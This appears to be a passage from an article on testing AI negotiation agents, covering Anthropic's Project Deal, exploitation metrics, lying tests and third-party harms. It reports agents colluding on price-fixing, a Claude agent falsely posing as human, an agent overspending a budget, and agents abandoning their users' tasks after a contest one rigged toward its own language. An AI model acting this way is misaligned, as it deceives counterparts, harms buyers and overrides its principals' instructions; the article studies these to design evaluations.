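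Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models, so developers already have to test for this shift. The effect also depends on the game. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games, and under strong competition greater capability did not always bring greater gains. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title (2026), which reports an earlier version of the work, found the clearest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in treaties. These findings about treaties are hard to reconcile, so it would be premature to rely on a treaty-like format to protect the weaker side.

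The thesis measures exploitation against a fair outcome. For items and treaties, the fair outcome is the deal with the highest Nash product. For public projects, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays according to what the project is worth to them. In the job offer, the logroll has the highest Nash product on the original menu, so the early start with a hybrid week gives the firm 5 points more than its fair payoff and the candidate 20 points less. A developer can report both figures.

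Other results support the same conclusion less strongly. In *GENSTRAT*, a model's overall ranking correlated more strongly with its own earnings from the contract negotiation (0.82) than with the joint value it created (0.54). In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by contrast, capability accounted for about 66% of the variation in efficiency that the design could explain, but for little of how the value was divided. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining in either study. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that longer reasoning shortened the talks without changing the buyer's share or the value of the contracts before the deduction for delay.

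### Project Deal and satisfied customers

Tests with people cost more and need more negotiations than developers may expect. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that they needed at least 100 human negotiations per agent for a reliable ranking. A developer needs about 200 negotiations with each version of the agent to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in walkaways from 10% to 20%. The participants should have payoff tables and earn money according to their points. Otherwise the developer can only ask whether they were satisfied, and people may be satisfied with a poor result.

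Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, is the best illustration. For one week, 69 employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. After an interview of less than ten minutes, the agents posted listings and haggled without consulting the employees again. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus versions was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

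For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates could overstate the advantage if Opus was better at picking promising deals.

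Participants rated the fairness of the Opus deals at 4.05 and the Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. A larger study might find that people notice the difference between the models a little. But these participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered, while an ordinary user sees only one.

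A principal's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of an agent. If the firm's agent splits both issues, the firm gets 25 points, 10 more than its BATNA, and may be pleased. The contract does not show that an early start with fixed home days would have brought it 48. Satisfaction also does not show whether the agent created value or claimed it from the other party. The better prices in Project Deal came at other employees' expense, whereas the extra deals probably made both parties better off.

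Users with weaker agents cannot make up the difference by asking for tougher tactics. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices in Project Deal once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that in Project Swap, ruthless instructions gained 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an upgrade from Haiku to Opus gained six times as much.

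### When no deal is possible and when a lie would pay

A developer can create a case with no deal that benefits both sides by raising both BATNAs in the job offer to 45. The logroll gives each side 40 points, so both would now be better off with no deal. The early start with two fixed home days gives the firm 48 and the candidate 40, so only the candidate would be better off with no deal. If the firm's agent signs the logroll, it has failed to account for its own BATNA. If it persuades the candidate to accept the early start with home days, it has learned to close deals that hurt the other side, and a script that checks only the firm's payoff would not detect this.

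The same test also needs cases where a deal is barely possible, because otherwise an agent could pass by leaving whenever the BATNAs look high. With both BATNAs at 39, the home days suit both sides again. In *GENSTRAT*'s contract negotiation, the five weaker models made all but one of the deals that left the accepting side below its walk-away value. A developer who trains a small model should therefore expect it to accept some deals that are worse than walking away.

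The test case where lying would help the firm's agent needs the same two kinds of firm as training, one where office work does speed up promotion and one where it does not. The candidate's agent believes what it is told. If the firm's agent says that office work speeds up promotion about equally often in both kinds of firm, it is making the claim because it works, whether or not it is true.

A few test runs without a lie are weak evidence that an agent rarely lies. If it tells no lies in 100 negotiations, its true rate of lying could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 negotiations without a lie, the upper limit is about 1%. At that rate, a firm that negotiates 10,000 contracts a year would still have about 100 deals with a lie in them.

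### Asking the counterpart after disclosure

The last check is for deception that the developer did not anticipate. After the talks, counterparts rate the deal, see the facts that affect what it is worth to them, and rate it again. As in the endorsement test, they also say whether they would have kept negotiating if they had known these facts.

Ratings can fall without deception, for instance because the facts remind a candidate of an option that neither side considered. The drop is therefore compared with the drop after talks with an honest scripted agent.

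AI counterparts can fill in the survey first, but their answers cannot replace people's. In the MIT competition, people and agents both rated their counterparts on a standard questionnaire about how the negotiation felt. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.54, so the agents' ratings accounted for only about 29% of the variation in people's.

### Losses to people outside the deal

All seven checks concern the two negotiating parties, and a deal can satisfy both parties by harming someone else. Early delivery creates $100 of value a month for the café and the roaster. If the van wakes the neighbours at five every morning and they would together pay $150 a month for quiet, the deal destroys $50 of value a month.

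Agents acting for competing sellers can make deals whose purpose is to harm buyers by keeping prices high. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers set prices and customers can go to the cheapest. Every agent had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, since sellers competing fiercely would also end up at the same price, near cost. An evaluator should therefore record how far prices stay above cost.

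An invented market illustrates the effect on the score. The product costs each seller $10, and 80 customers would pay up to $20 for it, while another 20 would pay up to $14.

| | Sellers compete at $11 | Sellers agree on $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | $100 | $480 |
| Customers' total gain | $780 | $320 |
| Total | $880 | $800 |

The price-fixing agreement scores very well as integrative bargaining if the score counts only the sellers' joint payoff. To include third parties, the developer lists, before the talks, the groups a deal might affect, gives each a payoff formula, and adds their weighted payoffs to the score. If the customers' gain has a weight above about 0.83, the competitive price scores higher than the agreed one. Weights suit cases like the delivery van, but the developer should count any price-fixing agreement as a failure whatever it scores, because competition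 law forbids price fixing in the United States and the EU.

Training for cooperation may make this problem worse. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to maximise the players' total payoff when their instructions covered several rounds and made clear that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. In one of the games, the players are firms choosing how much to produce, so the total payoff is their combined profit, and buyers pay for much of the increase.

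Agents do not always carry out their plans to collude. In *Colosseum* (2026), most models tended to collude when the researchers gave them a secret channel, but agents that wrote plans to collude often chose other actions, with little effect on the joint task. The score should therefore depend on what outsiders lose, with the messages as supporting evidence.

### Supplier negotiations

Large firms already use such agents with suppliers. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began renegotiating supplier contracts through a platform from the company Pactum in 2022, because human negotiators could not have handled each contract individually. PYMNTS, a trade news outlet, also names Maersk and Vodafone as users and describes the resulting contracts as binding. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic’s Project Deal* (2026), however, describes Pactum's agent as there to assist, not to lead. The difference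 matters because a person who approves each contract can catch mistakes that an autonomous agent would let into a signed contract.

The number of contracts doesn't show whether suppliers gain from them. A small supplier has less bargaining power than Walmart and may accept later payment because it needs Walmart's business. A firm that wants to know whether its agent bargains integratively could have an outsider ask a sample of suppliers what each changed term costs them. If the firm saves $10,000 by paying 30 days later but the supplier has to spend $12,000 on borrowing, the change leaves them $2,000 worse off in total.

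### What the agent discloses and what it may decide

A counterpart should know from the start that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents, and whether the agent's acceptance binds that principal. Agents do not reliably make clear that they are AIs. While arranging a day out with a dog in Project Deal, one Claude agent falsely claimed that its reply was late because "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the agent had slipped into playing a human on the internet.

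The last point affects the bargaining because a candidate who knows that the firm must approve the contract can keep a concession in reserve. If the firm's agent appears to have full authority and then returns from the firm with new demands, the candidate has already revealed what matters most to them.

Software outside the language model should enforce spending limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900, apparently because that was a discount from the usual $1,000. A script that checked each acceptance against the budget would have blocked the purchase.

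Agents can also give up their assigned task in a negotiation. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a performance contest. The agent assigned Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for. *Getting to Yes* reasonably recommends agreeing on an objective standard, but an agent should have its principal's permission before it lets one decide whether to abandon the assignment.

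Other decisions are less clear-cut, and an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any time. A simple rule is to ask when

chance of a mistake × loss from the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose the candidate's agent is about to accept two fixed home days but estimates a 30% chance that the candidate also dreads the commute, which would make the deal 9 points worse than full remote work. The expected loss is 2.7 points, so a question that bothers the candidate as much as losing 1 point is worth asking.

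Anthropic is reportedly taking advice on matters including how often an agent should ask. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was consulting law firms to learn how lawyers defend a client "sans écraser la partie adverse" (without crushing the other side), as Loupia (2026) puts it in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. The details are provisional because the newspaper relied on people familiar with the company's thinking and Anthropic declined to comment.

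NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* describes the idea of giving each agent a digitally signed document that verifies its user's instructions, its objectives and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney. The document would help a counterpart check the agent's authority, but the version the counterpart sees must leave out the principal's limit. If the roaster sees that the café's agent is authorised to pay up to $1,000 a month, it will ask for $1,000.

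Anthropic's researchers have also suggested licensing agents, much as brokers and advisers must pass an examination, and testing whether an agent has understood its client. One reason for such a test comes from Project Deal, in which an employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Before a negotiation, the client could choose between a few pairs of packages while the agent predicts the choices. If the predictions are little better than guesses, the agent should ask more questions before making an offer.
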